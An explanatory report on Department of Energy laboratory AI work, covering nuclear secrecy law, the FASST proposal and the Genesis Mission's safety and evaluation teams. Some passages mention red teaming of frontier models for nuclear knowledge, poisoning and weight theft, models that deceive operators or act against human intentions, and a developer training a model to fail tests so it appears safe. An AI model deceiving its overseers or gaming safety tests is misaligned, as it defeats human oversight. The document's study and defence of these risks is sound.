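# AI Programs at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratories and Their Safety Research

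## The national laboratories and the information they protect

The United States Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, which do research in physics, chemistry, biology, computing, energy and nuclear weapons. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. In 2024 the department proposed FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), a large AI initiative across the laboratories. Since November 2025 it has led the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science program that the president created by executive order. The department's AI safety and security research examines whether a chatbot could help someone build a bomb, how an attacker might corrupt or steal an AI system, and whether weapons scientists can trust the AI tools they use. Much of that work depends on information that federal law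 keeps secret, which limits what outsiders can learn about it.

### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

The government owns the laboratories, but outside organizations run 16 of the 17. A university, company or nonprofit signs a "management and operating" contract, hires the scientists and handles the daily work. These 16 are "federally funded research and development centers", a legal category for privately run facilities that meet a long-term research need the government can't meet with its own staff or ordinary contractors. The department manages the National Energy Technology Laboratory directly, according to *DOE Project Streamlining* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

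The department defends this arrangement on its *Office of Laboratory Policy* page. It says contractors can recruit scientists who probably wouldn't work for a government laboratory, and that it can replace a contractor without upending the laboratory. Fees are also low, averaging less than 3.5 percent of annual operating costs across the department's centers and less than 1 percent at the laboratories under its Office of Science.

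A few contractors help run more than one laboratory. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), a list from July, shows the Ohio nonprofit Battelle Memorial Institute as sole owner or partner at seven of the 16 laboratories. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley alone and has a share in Los Alamos and Livermore, while a Honeywell company runs Sandia. The contracts expire at different times. Argonne's contractor, which belongs to the University of Chicago, began a new five-year term on October 1, 2026 (Bennet, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*, 2026). Livermore's basic term ended on September 30, 2026, and HigherGov's *Justification for Other Than Full and Open Competition* (2024) sets out a planned extension to September 2031. Sandia's current contract runs to April 2027.

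A "government" weapons scientist usually works for a contractor, and the department governs that contractor by writing its orders into the contract. On August 5, 2026, the department approved a new security order, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaced eight older ones and gave officials at each site more room to judge risks. The old requirements stay in force for a contractor until someone formally changes its contract. At Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, that took 13 days, according to Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*. A contractor that breaks the rules on protecting nuclear secrets can face a civil penalty.

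Each laboratory also answers to an office within the department. The Office of Science oversees ten: Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC and Thomas Jefferson. Much of their work is basic research meant for publication. The Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories* page describes a yearly appraisal of the laboratories' contractors, which determines their fees and can lead to contract extensions.

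The three weapons laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress set up in 2000. Future of Life Institute's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)* lists its main jobs as maintaining the nuclear stockpile, reducing the danger from weapons of mass destruction abroad, supplying the Navy's reactors and responding to nuclear emergencies. NNSA is "semi-autonomous", meaning its administrator reports to the Secretary of Energy but can set separate policies for the agency unless the Secretary disapproves them. Los Alamos and Livermore design the part of a weapon that explodes, which the Department of Energy's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* page calls the nuclear explosives package. Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon. The remaining four laboratories belong to the department's energy and cleanup offices.

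Whether a project is secret depends on the information it uses, not on which office oversees the laboratory. Oak Ridge, under the Office of Science, also does classified work, and Livermore publishes a great deal of unclassified research.

### Restricted Data, clearances and controlled information

Officials classify most US government secrets under an executive order, but nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified or moved to another category.

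Taken literally, the Act's definition covers a fair amount of reactor engineering. The rule that implements the Act, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, narrows it with two lists of presumptions. Information presumed secret includes detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage, the critical steps in making nuclear material, and the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where those properties are mainly useful for weapons. Information presumed open includes basic science, civilian power reactors (though not uranium enrichment) and the general effects of nuclear weapons. Both presumptions can apply to the same substance. For example, the properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure are generally public, but its behavior inside an exploding weapon generally is not.

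Restricted Data has three classification levels, based on the harm a leak could reasonably cause: "exceptionally grave damage" to national security for Top Secret, "serious damage" for Secret, and "undue risk to the common defense and security" for Confidential. A separate category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. It mostly concerns the military use of weapons, and the Energy and Defense departments control it jointly.

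A person needs a clearance and a work-related need to know to see any of this information. The department's own two main clearances are Q and L. A Q clearance allows access to Restricted Data at every level up to Top Secret. An L clearance requires a lighter background investigation and covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, along with other classified information up to Secret. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) sets additional access rules for two categories of weapons data, Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, which deal with the features that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon.

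Anyone with a legitimate purpose may handle controlled unclassified information without a clearance, but laboratories can't freely post it online. UCOR, a cleanup contractor at Oak Ridge, was not due to switch to that label from the older "Official Use Only" until September 2026. One nuclear variety, the similarly named Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, has its own regulation. It covers such things as security measures at nuclear sites and some weapon information that was once classified. These categories matter for AI work because a set of test questions can contain no classified information and still be unfit for release.

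### "Born secret" and the Progressive case

Other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, hence the phrase "born secret". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it counts as classified until the department's Director of Classification decides whether it should be. The director considers, among other things, how widely known the information already is and whether it would help another country or a terrorist group, and must not classify it if there is significant doubt.

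In 1979 the government tested how far this reaches. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without access to classified material, had worked out an account of how a hydrogen bomb operates, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print it. On February 27 the magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

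In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of Morland's article with a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a full trial. *The Progressive* argued that Morland had only gathered what any diligent reader could find. The government answered that combining the information created the danger, and argued in a brief later quoted by the New York Law Journal that the article's being Morland's original work "would not change its status". Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to the skill needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends and develop a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a recipe. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He also thought that if allowing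 publication proved to be a mistake, it could never be undone.

The injunction didn't last. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne, one of the department's laboratories, wrote to a senator pointing out published sources for the secret. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. A later letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, was also published. The government then dropped the case, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and the article came out in November 1979. No higher court ruled on whether the government can classify what a private citizen works out from public sources.

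### What this means for an AI company

A language model does something like what Morland did, but much faster. It was trained on a large share of the public literature and can combine pieces of it on request, so it can produce a sentence that matches a secret even if nobody has leaked anything.

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Act could reach such a company. If a model's answer contains a weapon design, the company may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model learned from public sources. They think the problem is worse for models whose weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) anyone can download. If a user could extract the design, the weights might be Restricted Data too, and the company could never recall them. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would count as Restricted Data.

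The criminal provision that Warren applied also requires that a person have "reason to believe" the data will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson read Warren as having more or less inferred that belief from the harmfulness of the data. They add that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their own models, and that a prosecutor might use those warnings against them.

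They go too far, though, in seeing "a high chance" of liability. They cite no case in which a court has applied the Act to a model, and they rely on a single trial judge's vacated order, which they acknowledge isn't binding. In that case, officials had also read *The Progressive*'s article and told the editors it was harmful before the court found that the magazine had reason to believe so. A company whose model answers millions of questions a day has had no such warning about any particular answer.

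The current regulations also make it harder for the government to classify privately generated information than "born secret" suggests. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party generated outside a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then announce it in the Federal Register without giving details. More junior officials judged Morland's article in 1979. This requirement fits poorly with the presumption that new weapons information is secret from the start, and a company holding a worrying answer that no official has seen can't be sure of its legal position.

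An AI company cannot easily find out whether its model's answer is both correct and secret, because it needs someone who knows the secret to check. The regulations forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on suspected Restricted Data that they come across in the open literature, since any confirmation would tell an adversary which version is right. To learn what its model can do, the company therefore needs a formal arrangement with the government, and even then its uncleared staff may learn very little.

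### Three kinds of work

The laboratories' safety and security work on AI falls into three kinds, and each has a part that can happen in the open.

| Kind of work | Needs a clearance, weapons data or a secure facility | Can happen in the open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing commercial models for dangerous nuclear knowledge | Writing questions from classified knowledge; judging the answers against it | Tests built from published science; filters built from non-sensitive examples |
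| Studying attacks on AI systems | Attacks on classified systems; intelligence about real attackers | Attacks and defenses tried on public models and data |
| Assuring AI that the laboratories rely on | Checking models trained on weapons data | Methods for measuring error, tried on unclassified problems |

NNSA leads the government's testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page. A good list of test questions is itself sensitive, because it would show an outsider which steps in making a weapon are the hard ones. Commercial models normally run on company or cloud servers, so before cleared staff can type a classified question, someone has to set the model up in a place approved for such material. NNSA and the AI company Anthropic did this in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI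 will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been red teaming the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model (deliberately trying to draw out dangerous answers) since April, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before. The two later worked on a tool to detect troubling conversations about nuclear weapons, as FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes. A company can use such a tool on its ordinary traffic only if the tool reveals none of the classified information behind the experts' judgments.

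Research on attacks against AI models needs the least secrecy. Poisoning a model's training data, fooling it with doctored inputs and stealing its weights are problems of mathematics and engineering, which the regulations presume to be open, and researchers can study them on models that anyone can download. Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) works on such problems. The need for a clearance depends on the system under attack. A researcher can present a flaw in an image classifier at a conference, but the same flaw in software that weapons designers use could expose a vulnerability of the weapons themselves, which is presumptively Restricted Data.

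Assurance, meaning evidence that a system will do what people rely on it to do within stated limits, is the hardest of the three for outsiders to see. The department says that NNSA uses AI "surrogate models", which are fast approximations of slow physics simulations, and builds digital copies of existing weapons to predict how they will age. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* indicates that the Genesis Mission gives such tools more to do. A surrogate can be accurate across the cases it learned from and badly wrong just beyond them. Researchers can use harmless problems, such as airflow over a wing, to develop ways of detecting these errors. But judging whether a particular surrogate is good enough for a particular warhead requires the weapon's design and simulation data, so an outside scientist may be able to check the method but not the result.

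## The FASST proposal and its safety pillar

Safety research was one part of the FASST proposal. The money for the program never came, though some of the ideas outlived the name.

### From workshops to a proposal

The idea came from the laboratories, which held workshops on AI in 2019 and 2022 with well over a thousand researchers taking part. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the second series. All three weapons laboratories were represented on the committee that compiled it. Most of the report concerns uses of AI in science, such as fast substitutes for slow simulations, robots that run experiments, and "foundation models", which are large models that people train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users while the committee was compiling the report, and the committee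 added that public chatbots had revealed "a pressing need for fundamental understanding" of what such models could do and what risks they carried. It also worried that industry was hiring away the people who could develop that understanding.

In slides from October 2023, Jason Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory argued that the Department of Energy was well placed to lead the government's research on trustworthy AI, and that the country needed this research for reasons beyond the department's own missions.

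Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on May 7, 2024. He asked his audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Helena Fu, who ran the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said the program would take on problems that companies wouldn't or couldn't invest in. The president's budget request included $455 million. Divyansh Kaushik, a consultant at Beacon Global Strategies, called that a starting point and thought the program would arguably need tens of billions over five years.

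The laboratories' own plans were closer to Kaushik's figure. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a set of slides from that month, Argonne computer scientist Rick Stevens proposed three foundation models for particular fields of science in fiscal year 2026 and twelve by 2030. New computing capacity would grow fiftyfold over the same years. He wanted about 2,000 staff and 1,000 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or data) for training; he estimated that GPT-4 had used about 15 trillion. Safety was part of the case for FASST, but the main purpose was to build models and computing capacity. Stevens put most of his material on risk in backup slides, and complained that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks when it should have been investing to gain an advantage.

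On July 16 the department released a roadmap. On September 12 it asked the public for advice on 16 questions (Department of Energy, 2024). In one it asked how to weigh the benefits of openly releasing scientific models against national security, and in another it asked what should guide its red teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The rest were mostly about data, computing, applications, staff and partners.

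The plan had four "pillars":

- **AI-ready data:** cleaning and organizing the laboratories' classified and unclassified scientific data so that models could learn from it.
- **Frontier-scale AI computing infrastructure and platforms:** building the next generation of supercomputers, with less energy use per calculation.
- **Safe, secure, and trustworthy AI models and systems:** training and testing the models.
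- **AI applications:** adapting them to particular jobs in science, energy and national security.

### What the safety pillar promised

Despite its name, the safety pillar was mainly a plan to build models. *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024), a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quotes the department's description of the pillar, under which the laboratories would build, train, test and validate "frontier-class AI models for science" using the data from the first pillar. Stevens's slides show two families of these models, one for open science and one for national security, with many specialized versions derived from each.

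Stevens also said that a "trustworthy" model should obey the known laws of physics where the task requires it, give reproducible results, cope with noisy inputs, explain its reasoning, and resist attempts to make it reveal restricted information. The last requirement is very important for a model trained on weapons data. The SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, warned the department that models encode their training data and that an attacker may be able to recover that data from a model. Kaushik told Axios that a single frontier model trained on classified data could give an adversary a single place to attack.

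The department also argued that developing large scientific models would give insight into AI systems at scale, and so make it possible to "predict and manage emergent behaviors". An emergent behavior is something a model can do without having been trained for it, and it may appear only once the model is large enough. The department repeated a milder form of this promise in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In its report on models with openly available weights, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, also expected FASST to help assess the risks of "dual-use" foundation models, which have both civilian and dangerous uses.

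### What a laboratory can learn from its own models

The department was right about some questions. A laboratory that trains a model can run experiments that an outsider with access only to the finished model can't, because it has all of the training data, can save copies of the model during training, and can repeat the training with something changed. Suppose a model gives a correct answer about a sensitive step in nuclear chemistry. The laboratory can search the training data for the answer. If the answer isn't there, or if the model still gives it after retraining without the relevant passages, the model has probably combined public facts, much as Howard Morland did.

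Owning a series of models also helps with prediction. Researchers could measure an ability in small models, forecast when it will appear in a larger one, and then train the larger one to check the forecast. They could also plant harmless "secrets" in the training data and measure how easily an attacker can extract them. It would be sensible to do this before training any model on real secrets.

FASST would have provided models to experiment on, but training them wouldn't by itself have provided a way to forecast what they would do. Stevens included "How to assess emergent behaviors" in his list of open questions.

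The results might not carry over to chatbots, either. Fu said FASST was less about the general models behind chatbots than about models that have the language of biology, chemistry or physics. An unexpected ability in a model trained on fusion experiments is weak evidence of whether a commercial assistant will help a novice make a weapon. A science model trained largely on text and code would be a better stand-in, though it would still lack the assistant's later training and safeguards.

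Scale is also a problem, because a laboratory would need a model about as capable as the companies' to see a dangerous ability before they do. Glenn Lockwood (2024), who had left a department laboratory and was working in the AI infrastructure industry, wrote of the "staggering pace and scale" at which companies were solving computing problems that the laboratories had faced for decades. If the laboratories' models trailed the frontier by a year or two, researchers would mostly be explaining behavior that companies had already seen, which could be valuable science but would give little warning.

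Many of the urgent safety questions concern a particular commercial product. They include whether the model, with its filters on, gives real help to someone building a radiological weapon, whether users can get around the filters, and whether a thief could take the weights. The answers depend on the company's data, training, software and security, so a laboratory can get them only with the company's cooperation. NNSA was already red teaming models under a 2023 executive order when Turk announced FASST. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 then called for safety tests in classified settings, as Axios reported. None of this work required the laboratories to train a frontier model. If a model's weights are downloadable, a laboratory can run, alter and attack it without the developer's cooperation, but usually can't inspect its training data.

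Stevens made a better safety argument for FASST. He said a government that wants to regulate AI needs expertise independent of the industry, and that the department could be a "trusted neutral party". People who have trained a large model know what to ask a company and can tell when an answer is evasive. This argument depends more on the laboratories' staff than on their discoveries, and it holds even if their models are second-rate.

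### The Department of Energy AI Act

On July 10, 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (S. 4664) to establish FASST in law. The bill would have given the Secretary of Energy 180 days to set up the program, with at least eight AI research centers at the laboratories.

The bill would also have ordered a "comprehensive program" to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems, in consultation with the secretaries of defense, homeland security and commerce and the heads of national intelligence and the National Security Agency. The department would have begun by drawing up a taxonomy of risks relevant to its missions. The misuse risks listed in the bill include the ability of AI "to generate information at a given classification level", to help generate nuclear weapons information, to assist with malware and with chemical, biological and radiological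 threats, and to undermine public trust. Two other items concern loss of control: systems that deceive their operators or work against the operators' goals, and systems that act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions.

The bill sets no deadline for the taxonomy, no schedule for tests, and no level of risk at which anyone must act. The department could have sought partnerships with companies but could not have demanded their models. It would have had to report its findings to Congress every year, but the bill does not specify whether the public would see them.

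The bill also defines "frontier AI" oddly, as the "leading edge of AI research that remains unexplored", including models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, that last part describes models nobody has built yet. The bill then adds any model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but size is a poor guide to ability. Stevens judged a version of Meta's Llama 3 with about 400 billion parameters to be close to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and noted a general push to get the same capability from smaller models. The risk program doesn't depend on this definition, because it covers AI systems of any size.

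Under the bill, a "foundation model" must be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public health, or be easy to modify to become so. This definition appears to come from the 2023 executive order, which used nearly the same words for dual-use models. The bill also directs the department to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science, but on a strict reading, the definition covers only potentially dangerous models and excludes harmless science models.

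The Senate energy committee rewrote the bill before sending it to the full Senate in November.

| Subject | Introduced text, July 2024 | Reported text, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for FASST | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No amount |
| Research centers | At least eight, each receiving at least $30 million a year | At least eight, with no minimum funding |
| Risks in the taxonomy | Seven | Nine, adding vulnerability to data compromise and to other emerging risks |
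| Workforce | At least 500 new researchers and 10 percent of the money for education and training | At least 500 new researchers |
| Foreign visitors | No provision | Counterintelligence review of visitors from certain countries |

The most important change was to the funding. Utility Dive, an energy trade publication, and others reported FASST as a program of $2.4 billion a year, or $12 billion in total, but those figures appear only in the July text. Even that text would only have authorized the funding, and the department would have needed a separate appropriation before it could spend anything.

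The committee also put more emphasis on security. It added "secure" next to "safe" in several places and told the department to restrict some datasets as well as distribute them. The new section on visitors included a finding that about 40,000 foreign citizens, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia, received access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023.

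The committee's version of the Senate bill reached the Senate calendar on November 21, 2024, but went no further, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The House companion bill, H.R. 9671, passed its committee by voice vote on September 25, a week after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

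### What commenters asked for

Hanke and colleagues gave the fullest advice on red teaming, proposing four steps. The department would first name the capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. It would then set measurable thresholds before testing and attach a countermeasure to each. Next it would run repeatable tests before a model's release, including controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Finally it would apply the countermeasures, which could range from checking customers' identities to stopping development. Setting the thresholds early makes it harder to decide afterward that a bad result was acceptable.

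They suggested testing whether a model can make a harmless microbe spread more easily, so that no one would have to make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether a model's design works. They also asked the department to test models in combination, since one model's output might become dangerous when used by another model or an automated laboratory.

In its *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, asked the department to look beyond malicious users and also test for "technical risks", which can cause harm when nobody intends any. It recommended working with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called CAISI, and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It also proposed that the department use the test results to decide which parts of a model to release and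 how carefully to check users.

Two groups pressed for more openness. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, said FASST should be public by default and that the department should do its red teaming with help from open-source developers. It argued that many people examining a model will find more of its faults. The digital-rights group Public Knowledge also favored releasing model weights, but its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) paired this with red teaming, "rigorous safety testing" and phased release.

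The two positions are fairly close on data. Hanke and colleagues wanted most biological data to stay open and would have withheld only the data and models that carry pandemic-level risks. Mozilla's request for open datasets covered unclassified ones. They differ more sharply over who should see the tests. Hanke and colleagues warned that detailed results could serve as "misuse roadmaps", and that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to fail them and so appear safe. Hanke and colleagues have the better case, at least for nuclear and biological tests. Mozilla's argument works well for ordinary software, where the person who finds a flaw can help fix it for everyone, but it works badly for a model that can help someone make a weapon, because people who have already downloaded the weights can ignore the fix.

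Their approach has a cost, which they acknowledged: there aren't many specialists who can judge the answers.

### After January 2025

The Department of Energy reopened the comment period in December 2024 because of the interest it had received. Its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) still called FASST "proposed" and set a new deadline of February 17, 2025. By then, the officials who had designed the program had been working under the new Trump administration for four weeks.

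FASST seems to have lapsed without a formal cancellation. Lockwood is one of the few to state plainly what happened to it, writing in personal notes that it had no funding as of November 2024 and that the Genesis Mission later replaced it.

The Department of Energy revived FASST's plans for data and models under a new law. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), issued on November 13, stated that the department intended to form a consortium with private partners to curate scientific data from across the laboratories. The request cited section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, that year's large budget act. The president launched the Genesis Mission later the same month.

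## The Genesis Mission and its safety and security work

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. The order compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project and directs the Secretary of Energy to join the laboratories' computers, data and instruments into one AI system. It includes several security rules but doesn't call for safety research or contain the word "safety".

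### What the order requires

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, names this system the American Science and Security Platform. It consists of supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), simulation and prediction tools, foundation models for particular sciences, access to scientific data, and experimental and manufacturing equipment that AI can direct. Most of this was already in FASST, but the order emphasizes agents more. They would test hypotheses and run parts of the research themselves.

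The president's science adviser coordinates the agencies that take part. The Secretary runs the Mission inside the department, where Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, is its director. The order gave the Secretary six deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 national challenges that AI might help solve |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify the computing, storage and networks available from government and industry |
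| March 24 (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add outside data securely |
| July 22 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
| August 21 (270 days) | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24 (one year) | Send the president the first annual report |

The platform must meet the government's requirements for classification, cybersecurity and "supply chain security". The order doesn't define that last term, which usually means checking that suppliers haven't tampered with hardware or software. The order doesn't change classification law, so moving Restricted Data onto the platform doesn't let more people see it. Companies and universities that use the platform must follow uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity, including export controls, and the Secretary must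 set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users. The order encourages but doesn't require other federal agencies that contribute data to adopt security measures suited to the risk.

These controls limit who can reach the data and the models. Safety research would study what the models do once an authorized person is using them. For example, a vetted chemist might use an approved agent on an approved computer to control a robot that mixes reagents. Vetting the chemist doesn't show whether the agent will misread a sensor or find a way around a limit the chemist set.

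The order comes closest to addressing this problem in the 240-day review of robotic laboratories, which must cover the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed work. Those standards could include safety rules, but the order doesn't require them to. It also doesn't require the annual report to mention accidents, misuse or failures of the models. The report must cover the platform's status, its integration across the laboratories, its users, research results, partnerships, and any further authority or help the department needs.

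### Who builds the platform

Work on the platform began with a round of awards in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a slide deck from early 2026, shows three groups building it. The Office of Science funds the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) and the American Science Cloud, and NNSA funds its own teams.

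ModCon develops models, data standards and shared software. Its director is Rick Stevens, the Argonne computer scientist whose 2024 slides set out the model-building plan for FASST. Its deputy director is Court Corley of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. By May 2026 it was supporting 16 early "model teams" in fields such as fusion, power grids and particle accelerators, according to the Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026).

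The American Science Cloud gives scientists one system for using computers and data that stay at the separate laboratories. It handles logins, permissions and "secure enclaves", which are walled-off areas for sensitive work. As of the department's early-2026 slides, a department-wide group of experts was still devising the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. The twelve laboratories listed as the cloud's partners don't include Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia.

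The slides contain very little about the NNSA teams. A chart shows them unnamed in a separate box, with a note about "strong collaboration" with the other teams. NNSA is also handling the security-focused challenges through a "separate mechanism", outside the open competition for everyone else. Most of the work with weapons data will probably happen there, so the public has the least information about the part of Genesis where a mistake could matter most. The two sides do share some things. For example, ModCon is building a search tool that draws on about 300 descriptions of models and agents from across the department, including NNSA's.

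In an overview, the Department of Energy sorts the laboratories' Genesis work into five teams, for data, infrastructure, models, national challenges and partnerships. The safety team belongs to a unit inside ModCon and is not one of the five.

### The safety team and the evaluation team

That unit is called BASE, for baseline AI capabilities, and it builds tools for all the model teams to share. Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley and Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest co-lead it. Hodas also leads its safety and security team, and Wild leads its evaluation team.

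The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), a set of slides from an April town hall, names eight people on the safety team: five from Pacific Northwest, two from Thomas Jefferson and one from Oak Ridge. Their stated aim is to develop methods and safeguards that "guarantee safety and security" throughout the life of a scientific model. Nobody knows how to guarantee that for a large neural network, and the tool the team is building is more modest than this aim.

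The tool is a group of AI agents. A model's developers supply its source code, its weights, an account of how they designed and trained it, instructions for running it, and sample inputs and outputs. A "fingerprinting" agent uses language models to organize this material into a dossier for other agents to use. One estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are, another tries to explain how the model gets from an input to an output, and a red team and a blue team look for weaknesses and try to exploit or defend them. The developers then get a report with suggested actions. Scientists can run the tool on a laptop or in a test environment, or set it to run automatically as they change their code.

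This is a sensible design for scientific models. Many of them are surrogates, which can fail on problems unlike those they were trained on, and an uncertainty estimate can help scientists recognize when a result may be unreliable. The automatic option also helps, because a busy team is more likely to use a check that takes no effort.

The tool will work less well on commercial models, because it is designed to use a model's weights and an account of its training, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't usually provide. The platform already uses these companies' products. ModCon's data-preparation software works with Claude and Codex, among others, and the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* describes a library of "Genesis Skills" written for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The safety team could still attack an agent built on one of these models from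 outside and study its answers, but it couldn't examine the model's internals.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have been working on tests for language models in science. They describe a system in which several agents work together to write dangerous or deceptive test prompts, sending back any that aren't good enough. The researchers pair it with layered defenses. One layer continuously attacks the system, another protects messages between agents, and a third guards the system's outer boundary.

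Wild's evaluation team has nine members from five laboratories. It is building a common test system where research teams can register a model, run it against benchmarks and compare its score with others on a leaderboard. The system also looks for strange responses, failures on rare cases and broken constraints, such as a prediction that violates a known physical limit. Human experts are supposed to review the results eventually. The team's hardest problem is judging a model when scientists don't yet know the right answer. This is common at the edge of research, and an ordinary benchmark needs a known answer to compare against.

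The model teams seem to want this help. When ModCon asked them which research tasks they most needed AI for, "adversarial evaluation" ranked third of 13 tasks, behind building surrogates and writing code. Five teams named it, though only a small number had answered by April.

The April slides list public code addresses for ModCon's multimodal and self-improvement teams but not for its safety or evaluation teams. The consortium has also published its templates for "model cards" and "agent cards", which are standard descriptions of what a system does and how to use it. Both templates have space for safety considerations. By April, the consortium had collected more than 330 cards. How informative a card is depends on who fills it in, and an entry about safety considerations does not show that anyone ran a test.

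### Twenty-six challenges and 297 projects

On February 9, 2026, the department launched another body with a similar name, the Genesis Mission Consortium, which brings together companies, universities and laboratories. RTI International, a nonprofit contractor, runs it through a unit called TechWerx. One of its four working groups covers "AI model development and validation", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). The others cover data, computing and robotics.

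Three days later the department published 26 challenges. NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry publication, counted seven on civil nuclear development and three on nuclear weapons and deterrence. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) describes nine of the 26, including better materials, cheaper electricity and a searchable database of eighty years of nuclear research. The call for proposals covered 17. None of the challenges in either group is about AI safety, and the "safer" in "Delivering Nuclear Energy that is Faster, Safer, Cheaper" refers to reactors.

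The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a longer edition of the list, includes several security challenges, such as detecting nuclear proliferation and responding to nuclear threats. The challenge closest to AI assurance is "Software Understanding for National Security". Judging by its title, it is about determining what software actually does, which would help with an AI system's ordinary code but much less with its weights.

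Other agencies have also joined. The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate did so in July 2026 to strengthen software assurance and critical infrastructure, GovCIO Media reported. It wants to use AI to find weaknesses in software, which is different from finding weaknesses in AI.

The call for proposals offered small nine-month "Phase I" awards and larger three-year "Phase II" awards. A Phase I team must build a research process that uses AI and measure whether AI gives it an advantage. On July 22 the department chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is Prometheus, in which Idaho National Laboratory will use AI to speed up the design and operation of nuclear plants.

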